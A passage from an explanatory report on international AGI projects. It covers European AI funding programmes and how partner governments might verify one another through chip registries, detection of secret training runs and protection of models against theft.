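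Governments could also postpone choosing a design. Forethought outlines an international convention under which the United States would pause frontier development for a month when AI reached agreed thresholds, and would invite other countries to draft treaties. Intelsat's members took about four years to negotiate their definitive agreements and bring them into force, so a month would probably be enough only if diplomats had prepared most of the text in advance.

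### What have governments paid for?

European officials have talked about a "CERN for AI" since 2024, but they have used the phrase for quite different things. One is RAISE, a pilot programme that began in 2025 with €107 million to give scientists better access to AI. It is closer to America's Genesis Mission than to an attempt to build AGI.

The European Future AI Lab is the closest thing to a joint frontier project. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that it will be a public-private venture with over €1 billion in initial funding and should open in the second quarter of 2027. Its founders want to rely less on American and Chinese providers, and could do so with good models that fell well short of AGI.

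More of the money is going into computing. In July 2026 the EU invited bids to build up to seven "gigafactories", very large data centres for AI, in a call worth €30 billion, according to EUbusiness' *EU launches €30 bn AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026). That is about a quarter of what Meta alone is spending this year. The European Commission wants the gigafactories running by mid-2028, but Stan (2026), in *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație*, reports that the plan has a funding problem. In November the EU announced a further plan, which CNA's *EU plans 50 billion euro investment in AI, quantum computing* (2026) describes as an effort not to lose more ground to the United States and China.

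None of these programmes appears to have AGI as its stated goal. Europe may also be moving too slowly to catch up. An EU envoy said at the end of November that it had 12 to 18 months to do so (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026), and the gigafactories are due to open at about the end of that period. A group that includes the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager wants Europe to have 15% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030 (Stanciuc, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*, 2026). This proposal comes from outside government and is not funded.

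Medium-sized states could try to build a frontier model without the United States. Belfield imagines them combining Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He considers this a poor second choice, partly because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American military protection. No such alliance appears to have funded an AGI project, but allies could use the possibility to bargain for a place in an American one.

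### Could partners check on each other?

Members of a joint project would need to know that nobody was building a second AGI in secret. They could start by counting chips. Belfield points out that only one to three companies control many steps in the production of advanced chips, whereas each of the nuclear goods under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Governments could give every new chip a number, record who owns it and send inspectors to check. If a country had diverted 1% of its registered chips, inspectors who asked to see 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. But these inspections would not reveal chips that smugglers had kept off the register.

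Finding a secret training run is harder, and how hard depends on the limit the partners choose. Nvidia's H100 chip, which went on sale in 2022, can do about a million billion calculations a second, and might average 40% of that during training. A run of 10^27 calculations, the limit in MacAskill's plan, would need about 320,000 of these chips running for three months. They would use as much electricity as a small city, so a country would struggle to hide them. A run of 10^24 calculations, MAGIC's limit, would need about 320 chips over the same period, and they would fit in one large room.

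Inspectors who find a large data centre still have to work out what it is being used for. Reinforcement learning makes this harder, because a model in training spends much of its time producing answers, just as it does when customers use it. Belfield describes several possible solutions. Auditors could send coded challenges to random chips, which would respond late if they were busy with undeclared work. Chips could also be designed to block a large run until every partner had approved it. Such features take years to develop and would not help with chips already sold. For now, partners would have to rely heavily on company records and on inspectors inside the buildings.

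Theft is probably the hardest to detect, because a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for AI models. In 2024, according to Belfield, no company had reached the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs but not a determined state. At the highest levels, staff might have to work in windowless rooms without their phones and ask permission to travel abroad, and many AI researchers would rather work somewhere else.

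Partners can count large groups of new chips fairly reliably, but they cannot yet be confident of identifying every training run or discovering a stolen model. Rendall and colleagues expect better software to make superintelligence possible on widely available computers in the long run. Limits on computing would then give partners more time, but not permanent control.

They see more promise in joint safety research, which could go ahead even if governments never agreed on inspections. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It did not need to check whether the Soviets deserved this help, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. A government that discovered how to keep AI under control would have a similar reason to tell its rivals, provided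 the discovery did not also make the rivals' AI much more powerful.
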